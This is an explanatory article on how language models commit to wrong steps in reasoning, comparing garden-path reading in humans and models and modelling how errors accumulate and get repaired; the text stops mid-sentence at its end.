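# Early wrong commitments in language model reasoning, and when models recover from them

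## How a reasoning model commits to an answer, and what revising it requires

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting what comes next. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer it, and researchers call that writing a chain of thought, or reasoning trace. Early in a trace, the model often commits to a reading of the question, an assumption, an intermediate result, or even a whole answer, and that commitment narrows everything after it. Early commitments can be harmless, and solving a problem probably requires a few. They cause trouble when they are wrong and the model keeps building on them. The model sometimes drops the mistake later and still reaches the right answer, but sometimes keeps justifying it to the end of the trace.

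Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long trace before answering, mostly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. For example, DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero by sampling 16 attempts at each problem, checking the final answers automatically, and adjusting the model to make attempts that scored above the average of the 16 more likely (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

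### Writing one token at a time

Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, a loop that *Cartridges* (2025) sets out in a few lines. For a text of n tokens the probabilities multiply:

p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

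The text to the right of the bar is the prefix, the part already written. It contains the user's question and the model's own earlier steps in one string, and the formula does not distinguish a number the user supplied from one the model got wrong. Both affect the next token. Because the software draws tokens at random, the same model may get the first step wrong in one attempt and right in another.

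Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. It compares the current token's query vector with the key vector of each earlier token, and takes most from the value vectors of the tokens whose keys match best. A token's internal states depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same however the text continues, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains. Software can therefore compute each token's keys and values once and store them in what is called the KV cache.

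When a model writes a wrong step, it computes the states for that step under whatever assumption produced it, and it can use those states when generating every later token. A later correction adds new states but leaves the old ones unchanged.

Ordinary decoding doesn't delete anything either. As Diab (2026) writes in *Reviser*, once the model has emitted a token, "a mistake can only be followed by more text". To correct an earlier line, the model has to add another that contradicts it.

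In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind, which drafts a whole block of text at once and can change any token in it on each of several passes. They asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told the model to state its answer before its reasoning. By the fourth pass, the model's top guess was 9. Over the next three passes, it filled in the reasoning below, then changed the 9 to 8, which is correct (the squares of 21 to 28). A model that writes one token at a time could only have corrected the 9 later in its output. But Engels and colleagues also saw cases in which DiffusionGemma committed to an answer before its reasoning had settled, and then had difficulty changing it.

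Some methods let an ordinary transformer remove earlier text, but the removed text can still affect what the model computes. Diab's experimental model can insert, move and delete words, but it reads its own history of actions, which still includes any word it typed and deleted. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent (a model working through a long task with tools) put stored states out of attention's reach without recomputing the states it keeps. However, *Memory as a cache* (2026) explains that each stored state depends on all the text up to that point. If a passage is removed from the middle, the model computed every later state with that passage in view, so the system must either recompute those states or accept the passage's remaining influence.

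### A sentence that forces a revision

Psycholinguists have long had a small, clean specimen of a wrong commitment. A garden-path sentence is a grammatical sentence whose opening invites an analysis that a later word rules out. One much-studied example appears in Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*:

> While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods.

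Read from left to right, *the deer* looks like the object of *hunted*, and this reading is the first analysis. The disambiguating word is *ran*, because it needs a subject and the deer is the only candidate. The reader now has to make *the deer* the subject of a new clause, which leaves *hunted* without an object. Linguists call this step reanalysis. A comma after *hunted* would have prevented the misreading.

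Christianson and colleagues remark that the literature generally assumed one of two outcomes, complete repair or outright failure to parse the sentence. Experiments with people and with language models have since cast doubt on that assumption. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) gives a concrete reason to doubt it for transformers. By the time the model reads *ran*, it has already computed the states of *the deer* as the object of *hunted*, and those states stay in the context unchanged. The states of *ran* and of the words after it can encode the corrected analysis. The context then holds both analyses, and what the model writes next depends on which it uses. Ding points out that this can't be determined from the architecture alone and has to be measured.

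Garden-path sentences are convenient to study because everyone can agree where the wrong analysis starts and which word refutes it. When a model reasons through a problem, however, no later word is guaranteed to rule out its mistake, so the model usually has to produce the refutation itself.

### The price of a shirt

Take a question from school arithmetic. A shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount; what was the original price?

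A tempting but wrong first step is to add 20% back to the sale price, which gives 40 × 1.2 = 48. The multiplication is correct, but it uses the wrong base. The shop took 20% off the original price, and 20% of the original price is more than 20% of $40. Taking 20% off $48 leaves 48 × 0.8 = $38.40, but the shirt costs $40, so $48 can't be the original price. The repair is to apply the discount to the original price, p, so 0.8 × p = 40 and p = 40 / 0.8 = 50.

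Now suppose that a trace already contains the line "Add the 20% back: 40 × 1.2 = 48." The model could continue it like this:

- "The discount was 20% of 40, which is 8, and 48 − 8 = 40. That confirms it: the original price was $48."
- "Check: 48 × 0.8 = 38.40, but the price should be 40. The discount applies to the original price, so the answer is 40 / 0.8 = $50."
- "The sale price is 80% of the original price, so the original price was 40 / 0.8 = $50."

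In the continuation that ends at $48, the model justifies its commitment and runs a check, which passes because it takes the 20% from the same wrong base as the original step. A check can't expose a wrong assumption that it also relies on, so a trace can contain many checks and still be wrong.

The other two continuations both end at $50, so a recovery rate (the share of cases with a wrong commitment that still end in a right answer) counts them equally. One announces the revision and gives the reason for it. The other is a silent bypass, in which the model ignores the wrong line about 48 and goes straight to the right calculation without mentioning the error. A search of traces for words like "wait" or "check" would miss it. R1-Zero-style training would reward both equally, because DeepSeek-AI rewarded correct final answers and the required format and put no constraint on the reasoning in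 between.

### What counts as a commitment

Many studies treat a model as committed to an answer, such as 48, when it writes that answer down. They look at candidate answers, which are answers stated within the trace before the final one and can be found just by reading. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that the traces of DeepSeek-R1 follow a regular course. The model defines the problem, works its way to an interim answer, and then reexamines its work, often several times, with "wait" or "alternatively" marking the turn. But a written answer may be weak evidence of commitment, because a model can write 48 in order to test it.

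Another approach is to cut the trace at some point and make the model answer immediately, which produces a forced answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, do this after every sentence. They close the reasoning section, append a phrase that prompts the final answer, and record the model's answer and its confidence, meaning the probability of the most likely next token. They count the model as having a guess only when its confidence is above the midpoint between its confidence with no trace and its confidence with the full trace. A guess is a "mid-guess" if it differs from the answer the model will finally give, and the "final guess" if it matches. The commitment boundary is the sentence that brings the largest jump in confidence.

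Other studies define the point of commitment differently. Suppose the forced answers after five successive sentences of a shirt trace are 50, 48, 48, 50 and 50. The right answer, 50, is available after the first sentence, but few people would say the model had settled on it by then. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore dates commitment from the first sentence at which the forced answer is correct and stays correct, which here is the fourth. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a study of models that reason about pictures, applies the same rule to wrong answers. It scores the options of a multiple-choice question at the start of the trace, at each quarter and at the end, and finds the first checkpoint at which the model's eventual wrong answer ranks top and stays there. If that happens by the midpoint, the study calls the commitment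 premature.

All these definitions require the finished trace. After the third sentence of the shirt example, nobody could know whether the model had committed to 48 or was about to change its answer. Forcing an answer is also an intervention. It shows what the model would answer if it had to stop there, but the model might have checked its work if allowed to continue.

A commitment can also mean an answer that researchers can decode from the model's internal states without cutting the trace, whether or not the text states it. Scalena and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that take these states as input, to predict whether the model was at the no-guess, mid-guess or final-guess stage. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the logit lens, which converts the states of an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last.

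An answer could be readable in the hidden states without affecting what the model does. To test for this, the same study removed the direction corresponding to the answer token from those states. This changed whether the final answer was correct in up to 23% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, and in up to 55% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on a set of logic problems. So the decoded signal influences the final answer, at least in these cases, though the size of the effect varies considerably with the model, the task and the layer.

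The measures can disagree about the same moment. A trace might contain no number yet, while forcing an answer at that point already yields 50. Or the text might show 48 while the internal states favour 50, in which case any later correction in the text would lag behind the internal change. A claim that a model "had committed by the midpoint" is therefore hard to evaluate without knowing which measure was used.

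### Noticing, locating, repairing

Getting from 48 to 50 takes more than one ability. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested separately whether models could find a mistake in a trace and whether they could correct a mistake once told where it was. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, divides the process further, into three tasks that experimenters can score separately. Detection means judging whether a solution is right or wrong, localization means naming the step where the first error occurs, and correction means producing a new solution with the right answer.

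In the shirt problem, noticing the mistake means seeing that 38.40 isn't 40. Locating it is harder. Rechecking the arithmetic line by line doesn't reveal it, because 40 × 1.2 is 48 and 48 × 0.8 is 38.40. The mistake is in the words "add the 20% back", which contain no calculation. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) accounts for this difficulty in its instructions to models, telling them to find the step where a key decision derailed the reasoning and warning that a misreading can look fine for several steps before it surfaces. Finally, repairing the mistake means working out that the solution is to divide by 0.8.

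These abilities don't have to work in sequence, and a model can reach a right answer without all of them. A model that notices the 38.40 but can't tell where it went wrong can still find the answer by trying 49 × 0.8, which is 39.20, and then 50 × 0.8, which is 40. In a silent bypass, the written reasoning contains the repair but no sign that the model noticed the error. A model can also correctly identify the choice of base as the error and still fail to repair it, for example by computing 40 × 0.8 = 32.

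It also matters whether the model revises alone or with the help of an outside program. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) have a model write its reasoning in separate steps and then name the first wrong one. An outside program cuts the trace just before that step, and the model continues from there. In the shirt example, the cut would fall before "add the 20% back". Since no token's states depend on later text, the remaining tokens' states are the same as if the model had never written 48. Without an outside program, a model revising within a single trace has to write 50 with 48 still in the prefix.

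## Garden-path experiments with human readers and language models

Psycholinguists ran garden-path experiments on people for decades before anyone ran them on language models, and many of the model experiments use designs from the human studies. The main surprise also came from the human studies, which found that readers who have clearly noticed that their first interpretation of a sentence failed often go on believing part of it.

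### At the disambiguating word

The sentence *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods* becomes confusing at *ran*. Lyn Frazier and Keith Rayner reported in 1982 that readers of such sentences typically look longer at the disambiguating words and often jump back to reread the ambiguous part. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013), in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, recorded the same pattern with sentences like "After the bank manager telephoned David's father grew worried …". Readers spent 592 milliseconds on average between first reaching *grew* and moving past it, including any time spent looking back, compared with 350 milliseconds when a comma followed *telephoned*.

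Rereading is a sign that the reader has noticed a problem. It doesn't tell us whether the reader ended up with the right interpretation.

### Wrong answers about the deer

Christianson and colleagues asked "Did the man hunt the deer?" In the sentence, the man hunted and the deer ran, but the deer is not the grammatical object of "hunted", so the researchers counted "yes" as wrong. In one experiment, 36 students saw the words flash up one at a time. In another, 36 others read whole sentences at their own pace. The percentages of "yes" answers were as follows.

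| Sentence | Word by word | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Garden path: … hunted the deer ran into the woods | 44.0 | 28.6 |
| The same, with "the deer that was brown and graceful" | 51.2 | 43.7 |
| Garden path, hunting implausible: … the deer paced in the zoo | 20.2 | 11.1 |
| The same, with the longer phrase | 43.7 | 31.4 |
| No garden path: … hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods | 21.4 | 10.7 |
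| The same, with the longer phrase | 31.0 | 16.3 |

The students rated their confidence in their wrong answers to the plausible garden paths at about 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 4, hardly below their confidence in the right ones, so they weren't just guessing.

Some of these answers can be explained by ordinary inference. If a man is hunting and a deer is nearby, a reader may infer that he is hunting the deer, regardless of what the grammar permits. The pheasant sentences are meant to measure this tendency, but they probably underestimate it because they name something else for him to hunt.

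The effect of length is harder to explain as inference. When people read whole sentences, the longer phrase added about 15 points to the plausible garden paths and 20 to the implausible ones, but only about 6 to the pheasant sentences. Ferreira and Henderson (1991) had already found that length alone doesn't make reanalysis hard. Adjectives before the noun (*the brown and furry deer*) did little harm, while a relative clause after it did a lot, because it puts more distance between the noun and the word that rules out the first analysis. Christianson and colleagues conclude that the longer readers have taken the deer to be the object, the less likely they are to revise that reading fully.

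A later experiment, in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), controlled better for inference by reversing the clauses, as in *The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted*, which keeps the content but removes the garden path. Each participant saw only one test sentence, so nobody could learn to expect the garden path. People answered 95.4% of simple questions correctly ("Did the deer run into the woods?") but only 37.0% of questions about the misreading, averaged over both clause orders.

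Whether the noun made a plausible object mattered more than the order of the clauses. For plausible pairs like the man and the deer, the garden path lowered accuracy, but the effect just missed statistical significance (p = 0.065). The effect was far clearer with verbs like *wash*. In *While the boy washed the dog barked loudly*, the boy washed himself, so answering that he washed the dog contradicts the sentence. Answering that the man hunted the deer only goes beyond what the sentence states, and Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the strictly accurate answer is "not necessarily". Wrong answers about the deer therefore reflect both inference and the first analysis, while verbs like *wash* give clearer evidence that the first analysis persists.

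### Priming by an analysis the reader has given up

Researchers can also look for traces of the initial misreading without asking about the sentence, by using structural priming, people's tendency to reuse a grammatical structure they have just processed. In *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences* (Van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues, 2006), people read a garden-path sentence and then completed a new one from a fragment such as *While the nurse washed*. If the object analysis were gone, their completions should contain objects no more often than after the same sentence with a comma.

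Garden-path sentences primed more completions in which the verb had an object. In the first of three experiments, these made up 33.6% of completions after a garden path and 29.1% after the version with a comma, according to Ding's summary. The difference is small, but no question had suggested the misreading to participants again. Van Gompel and colleagues offer two explanations: the first analysis may leave a memory trace, or readers may not fully reanalyze the sentence.

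### One analysis, several, or a good-enough one

Theories of reading had long differed on how many analyses of a sentence a reader holds at once. In serial theories, the reader builds one, finds at *ran* that it has failed, and builds another. In parallel theories, the reader holds several with different weights, and *ran* shifts the weight from one to another. Lingering misreadings are awkward for both kinds of theory because, as Slattery and colleagues point out, proponents of both generally assumed that the losing analysis stops mattering soon after the evidence rules it out.

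Christianson and colleagues proposed that readers aim for a "good enough" interpretation. On this account, the reader needs a subject for *ran* and takes *the deer*, but still treats it as the object of *hunted*. This leaves open whether the reader builds a defective structure for the sentence, or builds a sound one but fails to discard the old one. Slattery and colleagues designed two eye-tracking experiments to distinguish these possibilities.

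The first experiment used the word *himself*, which must refer to the subject of its clause. In some sentences *David's father* "grew worried and gave himself" some time to reply, and in others *David's mother* did. The mismatch between *mother* and *himself* can slow readers only once they have made *David's mother* the subject, which after a garden path requires reanalysis. It slowed them by 120 milliseconds after a garden path and by 118 in the comma version. So readers had built the right structure within a few words of the disambiguation.

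The second experiment tested whether readers retained their initial misreading. A first sentence began "While Frank dried off the truck that was dark green was peed on …", and the next sentence mentioned Frank "drying himself off". Readers who had parsed the first sentence correctly should have expected this. But readers' first look at *himself off* lasted 341 milliseconds, compared with 301 when a comma had prevented the garden path. The slowdown disappeared when *grass* replaced *truck*, presumably because people don't dry off grass.

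Slattery and colleagues conclude that two representations coexist for a while, one correct and one out of date. The evidence for the correct one is stronger. The evidence for the outdated one is a 40-millisecond effect among 28 readers, which was significant only in first-look times, not in measures that include rereading. They had predicted this pattern, though, because a reader who held only the wrong interpretation would have had to go back to the first sentence.

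### Surprisal gets the direction right and the size wrong

Language models have no eye movements to record, but they do assign a probability to each next word. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of that probability:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ p(w | the words before it)

Surprisal theory, which the linguist John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed, holds that the difficulty of a word is proportional to its surprisal, which is higher for less probable words. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/16 has 4 bits. With probabilities from language models, the theory predicts reading times on ordinary text quite well.

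Surprisal greatly underestimates how much garden-path sentences slow human readers. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) gives the example *The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef*. For sentences of this type, the surprisal of the disambiguating word and the two after it is about 4 bits higher in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, than for the unambiguous version (*who was fed*). Each extra bit adds about 2 milliseconds of reading time on ordinary sentences, so the predicted slowdown is 8 milliseconds, while human readers slow down by more than 300.

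Perhaps models find *was* less surprising than people do because they keep more parses of the sentence open. Timkey and colleagues tested this with recurrent neural network grammars, which predict words together with an explicit parse of the sentence. They varied the number of parses the model retained at each word from 1 to 1,000. Keeping fewer parses increased the predicted slowdown, with the best results between 2 and 10. With only one, the parses were so poor that the ambiguous and unambiguous versions were about equally surprising. But even when the researchers removed every parse compatible with the correct reading, the predicted slowdown was still far too small.

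So the number of parses can't explain the gap. Timkey and colleagues suggest that people have a separate reanalysis stage, which might start when surprisal spikes. They cite a 2025 eye-tracking study in which surprisal accounted for the slowdown when readers didn't look back, but badly underpredicted how often they looked back.

Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, defend surprisal theory. They trained GPT-2 models further on human reading times for garden-path sentences to make the models' surprisal match the delays. The tuned models captured the slowdown on new sentences with different ambiguous verbs, and on types of garden path left out of training. They also predicted ordinary reading better than before. This shows that a language model's surprisal can fit both kinds of text. But Yoshida and colleagues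 trained on the slowdowns that surprisal was supposed to explain. They ask what evidence could now refute the theory, and it remains open whether human reanalysis is a separate process.

### Two readings at once

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) looked for competing readings of a sentence inside two small models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, each active on only a few kinds of input. Some features in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model detect subjects and others detect objects. In *After the politician signed the bill*, *the bill* can be the object of *signed* or the subject of the next clause, and features for both readings were active on *bill*.

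These features affect what the model predicts. When Hanna and Mueller switched the subject features on, switched the object features off, and adjusted the features for clause endings, the model's preferred continuation reversed. Switching random features had no effect. At this stage, the model is more like the reader described by parallel theories than the one described by serial theories.

Hanna and Mueller then asked whether a model repairs its first analysis after the disambiguation or builds a new one. Pythia answered questions no better than chance, so they used Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, which answered 71% to 83% of garden-path questions correctly. The features behind its answers barely overlapped with those that had tracked the grammar (0% for one type of garden path and 0.2% for the other). Many of the answer features promoted "Yes" or "No", including some that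 respond to phrases like "Of course". They found neither repair nor reanalysis in the human sense, but their method captured only part of each mechanism, so they can't rule out that reanalysis happens in features they missed.

### Answering with and without a trace

Larger models also misread garden-path sentences. Amouyal and colleagues asked people and models from five families the same questions. The best model, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, averaged 78% correct. Like people, the models made more errors on garden-path sentences than on versions with the clauses reversed, and more errors when the noun mistaken for the verb's object was a plausible object than when it was an implausible one. Within each family, larger models came closer to the human ranking of the items by difficulty.

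Yes-or-no questions can mislead, so the researchers also had models split each sentence in two. The right result for the deer sentence is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost every model did this correctly more than 90% of the time when the clauses came in the easy order, and every model did worse on garden paths. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. In a follow-up, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), the same researchers tested seven hard structures, four of them garden paths. Ding's summary is that the difficulty persists across model sizes.

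A transformer passes *ran* through the same stack of layers as any other word, and it can't reread the earlier words as a person can. It has to do much of any extra work on the sentence by generating more text. Prompting models to reason step by step produces such text, but it didn't significantly change the results when Amouyal and colleagues tried it.

Marjanović and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 garden-path sentences with comprehension questions, along with closely matched controls. The model's reasoning traces were slightly but significantly longer for the garden-path sentences, and trace length correlated with how accurately people answered the same items. The difference was much larger for comparative illusions, which sound acceptable but make no sensible comparison (for instance, they might compare a number of girls with John). Those traces were on average over 1,000 tokens longer than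 the traces for their controls.

The extra length may reflect more repetition rather than more revision, so it is not clear evidence that the model does something like rereading. R1 also produced long traces for the control sentences. On one easy control, it kept reconsidering whether the verb had an object, a question no ordinary reader would need to raise. On some others, it continued after reaching an answer. The traces for garden-path sentences were also more repetitive than those for the controls. Marjanović and colleagues warn against comparing longer traces closely with human thought.

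### What remains in the context

None of these model experiments show what the first analysis does to later text. Ding tested this with a version of the priming experiment, using 24 open models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters. The model reads a garden-path sentence, the prime, and then an unrelated target such as *While the nurse washed the baby*. Ding measures how strongly the model favours *the baby* as the object of *washed*:

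L = log P(While the nurse washed the baby,) − log P(While the nurse washed, the baby)

The two strings differ only in the position of the comma. A higher L means a stronger preference for the object.

Ding uses four primes to control for two confounds. If the study only compared L after the garden path with L after its comma version, a difference might just mean that the model had become more likely to leave out commas. Changing the verb instead would introduce a different confound.

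| Label | Prime | Comma? | Can the verb take an object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | No | Yes |
| NB | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | No | No |
| CUE | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | Yes | Yes |
| NC | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | Yes | No |

The residue, the influence that the abandoned analysis keeps, is then

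A = (L_GP − L_NB) − (L_CUE − L_NC)

Suppose that a missing comma raises L by c, the verb *hunted* raises it by v, and the abandoned analysis raises it by r. Only the garden path includes r, because only that sentence combines a missing comma with a verb that can take an object, which leads the model to build the object analysis and then have to drop it. Relative to NC, the garden path therefore scores c + v + r, NB scores c, and CUE scores v. The first bracket equals v + r and the second equals v, so subtracting the second from the first leaves r.

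The residue was positive in all 22 models in this experiment, and clearly so in 21. It averaged 0.72 nats (natural-log units), which roughly doubles the odds. For comparison, Ding used a prime in which the deer really is the object of *hunted*, *While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods*. Measured by the residue, the reading that the garden-path sentence had ruled out primed the models 76% as strongly as this correct one.

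The size of the residue depends on the material. The median was 0.36 nats on a held-out set of sentences and 1.05 on the items from Christianson and colleagues. For a second type of garden path (*The student forgot the solution was in the back of the book*), it was only 0.03, though even a real object had little effect there. When 12 of the models wrote their own completions, the residue was an average increase of 5 percentage points in objects.

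Ding also tested other explanations for the effect. The prime *While the man hunted they ran into the woods* lacks a comma, but *they* can't be an object. If the models were only copying a punctuation habit, this prime would have had as large an effect as the garden path, but its effect was smaller. About two thirds of the residue required a noun phrase that could have been the object. Another prime, *While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods*, contains the words *hunted the deer*, but its grammar rules out the object reading from the start. Its effect was typically 12% of the garden path's, but reached 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and more than half in two Qwen models. In those three models, some of the residue may come from the sequence *hunted the deer* rather than from a full analysis that the model abandoned.

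### An opposite effect from the same sentence

A garden-path prime could also make the model assign more probability to later garden paths. To test this, Ding measured the surprisal of *cried* in *While the nurse washed the baby cried*. This adaptation would make *cried* less surprising after a garden-path prime, while a lingering bias towards reading nouns as objects would make it more surprising. On average, the surprisal was only 0.05 nats higher after a garden-path prime, and the direction of the effect differed from model to model.

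Ding attributes this to two effects that nearly cancel. The residue raises the surprisal of *cried*, while adaptation towards the resolved structure lowers it. The adaptation should grow with the surprisal of the disambiguating word, and in 21 of 22 models it did. In a stricter test, Ding kept the beginning of each prime fixed and varied only its continuation, so that the object analysis stayed the same while the surprisal of the ending changed. More surprising endings produced more adaptation in the three models where the earlier analysis had shown the effect, and made almost no difference in the two where it hadn't.

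The adaptation also complicated the comparison from the original human study, where people spoke their completions aloud and punctuation couldn't interfere. After garden-path primes, up to 29% of a model's completions were garden-path sentences without commas. These count as completions without an object, so the plain difference that van Gompel and colleagues measured was negative in most Llama and Qwen models, by as much as 17.6 points. Excluding those completions made the difference positive in all 12 models.

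### Where the residue comes from

The residue in later text could come from the model's unchanged states for *the deer* or from its newer states for *ran into the woods*. Ding distinguished between these sources by activation patching, overwriting some of a model's states with states from another run and observing what changes.

The replacement states for *the deer* came from the comma version, where the model had processed it as a subject from the start. Substituting these states left an average of 37% of the residue across nine models. In the two largest models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, about 1% remained, although the margin of error extends to roughly 20%. Replacing the states of the main clause left the residue largely intact. So the old analysis affects later text mostly through the words that the model processed before there was any sign of a misreading.

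As a check, Ding replaced the states of *the deer* with states that also encoded it as an object but came from a slightly different context. Most of the residue survived, so the first result wasn't just damage from the procedure. This fits what Slattery and colleagues concluded about people, except that in a transformer the two representations have separate locations. In people the old one presumably fades, but a transformer keeps its states as long as the text stays in the context.

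### Statements that a later sentence corrects

Errors in reasoning rarely involve grammar, so Ding's experiment without garden-path sentences may be the most relevant. The model is given something like "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and has to continue "To confirm, the meeting is on". In the control, the first sentence says that a dinner is on Thursday, so *Thursday* appears equally often but never as the day of the meeting.

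In 8 of 9 models, the prediction shifted towards the corrected value (*Thursday*) by 0.6 to 2.3 nats compared with the control, which multiplies the odds of *Thursday* against *Monday* by about 2 to 10. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it shifted away from *Thursday*. A shift towards *Thursday* doesn't always produce a wrong answer, because a model that strongly favours *Monday* can still answer *Monday*.

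The route by which *Thursday* reached the answer also differed from the route in the garden-path case. Ding traced it by blocking attention between chosen positions. In six models, *Thursday* reached the answer indirectly, through the positions after the first statement, including the correction itself. In the other three, including Llama-3.1-70B, the answer drew directly on the first statement.

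### Predictions that failed

Ding recorded predictions before each confirmatory experiment, and several turned out wrong. One experiment put a sentence such as *The man had been tracking the deer since dawn* before the prime to strengthen the object analysis. This was supposed to raise the model's expectation of an object in more than 70% of the items, but it did so in 48% to 64%, so the test was uninformative. The causal evidence for the residue therefore comes from interventions in the internal states of six to nine models. The expected link between the strength of the first analysis and the residue, measured by the surprisal of *cried*, held in only 6 of 15 models on new sentences. Neither that link nor the adaptation generalized to the *forgot the solution* type of garden path. For the corrected statements, Ding had expected that replacing the states of the original sentence would remove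 the pull, but it mostly remained.

Ding also chose the four-prime formula after seeing results from two models, but the later replications make it unlikely that this choice produced the residue. All the sentences were in English, the corrected statements came from ten templates, and the experiments included no closed models.

### How far the analogy goes

The later words of a garden-path sentence show the reader that the first interpretation was wrong, but a model that makes a mistake in a math word problem usually has to work that out for itself. Garden-path experiments therefore measure how much of a mistake remains after the text has ruled it out, not how often a reasoning model would discover its mistake by itself.

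The errors also differ in kind, because a garden-path sentence is correct text analyzed wrongly, while a bad step in a trace is wrong text that the model can read and copy as it generates later tokens. The meeting that moved from Thursday to Monday is a closer match, though the experimenter wrote both the mistake and the correction. Ding infers that adding a correction works less well than removing the corrected text, as some methods do with wrong steps in a trace. Ding also suggests that this helps explain why models rarely retract wrong answers. That is plausible, but a shift in next-word odds is quite different from a refusal to retract.

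The models in Ding's experiments also didn't write reasoning traces, so the experiments don't show what happens when a model goes on for a thousand tokens after correcting itself. It might repeat the right value so often that the old one stops having an effect, or it might keep mentioning the old one.

A wrong reading can linger in more than one way. Like people, Ding's models often answered that the man had hunted the deer, and did so more often when the ambiguous phrase was longer. But the sentences that produced the most wrong answers weren't the ones that primed objects most. Among the ten models that could handle the control questions, the correlation between the two measures across items ranged from −0.30 to 0.15. Noisy measurement doesn't explain this, since each measure gave consistent results across two halves of the data. Hanna and Mueller similarly found that the features used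 to answer questions weren't the ones used to follow the grammar. A model may therefore give the right answer while an abandoned analysis still affects what it writes next, and a wrong answer needn't come from that analysis.

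## Error snowballing in theory and in measurement

An abandoned reading may do little harm if it only shifts the probabilities of the next few words. It could do much more if errors snowball, meaning that each mistake makes the next more likely. Snowballing is easy to confuse with the way small independent risks add up over a long text. The independent case is a baseline that shows how often reasoning traces would go wrong if errors did not influence each other.

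### Small risks over many steps

Suppose that each step of a trace has a chance e of going wrong, whatever happened before, and that the model never repairs anything. The chance that a trace of n steps contains no error is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 0.01 and n = 100, this is about 37%. For 500 steps, it is below 1%.

In 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun used this calculation to argue that models writing one token at a time inevitably drift away from correct answers. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) calls this argument the "snowballing errors" criticism, although in the formula one error does not cause another.

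In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula to calculate how long a task can get before the success rate falls to one half. The answer is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e), which gives 69 steps for an error rate of 1% and 693 steps for 0.1%. They also found that GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, could look up and add 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy. With no recovery, that requires an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step. The formula thus gives how low e has to be for a task of a given length, but sets no fixed limit on what models can do.

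### Adding a chance of recovery

Now suppose that a model that has gone wrong has a chance r of getting back on track at each step. Let aₙ be the chance of being on track after n steps. The model is on track after the next step if it was on track and made no error, or if it was off track and recovered:

aₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)·aₙ + r·(1 − aₙ) = r + (1 − e − r)·aₙ

This stops changing when a = r/(e + r). Subtracting that value from both sides shows that the distance to it shrinks by a factor of (1 − e − r) at every step. The trace starts on track, so a₀ = 1 and the initial distance is e/(e + r). Therefore

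aₙ = r/(e + r) + (e/(e + r))·(1 − e − r)ⁿ

With r = 0, this is the original formula again. For an error rate of 1%, it gives the following results.

| Chance of recovery per step | On track after 100 steps | On track in the long run | Recovery rate at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 50% | 32% |
| 0.10 | 91% | 91% | 86% |

The last column covers only the 63% of traces that contain at least one error. The share of traces with no error is 37% in every row, so the whole improvement comes from traces that recovered from an error.

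Without recovery, the chance of being on track falls to zero, however small e is. With any constant r above zero, it levels off at a value that depends only on the ratio of r to e. A model that errs five times as often but also recovers five times as often is therefore just as reliable in the long run.

The same formula appears in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), where each step is a full round in which the model reviews its previous answer. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, apply the two-state idea to single steps of a solution. They train a model to estimate a "break" and a "repair" probability for each step, and use these probabilities to score unfinished reasoning. They point out that in PRM800K, a widely used set of human judgments on mathematical reasoning, the annotators stopped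 at the first error. Such data can help estimate e but not r.

### Where the assumptions fail

Real steps don't all carry the same risk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens follow easily from the text around them, and that only about 5% to 10% involve a decision that depends on distant context. They split the n tokens of a text into k key tokens and the rest:

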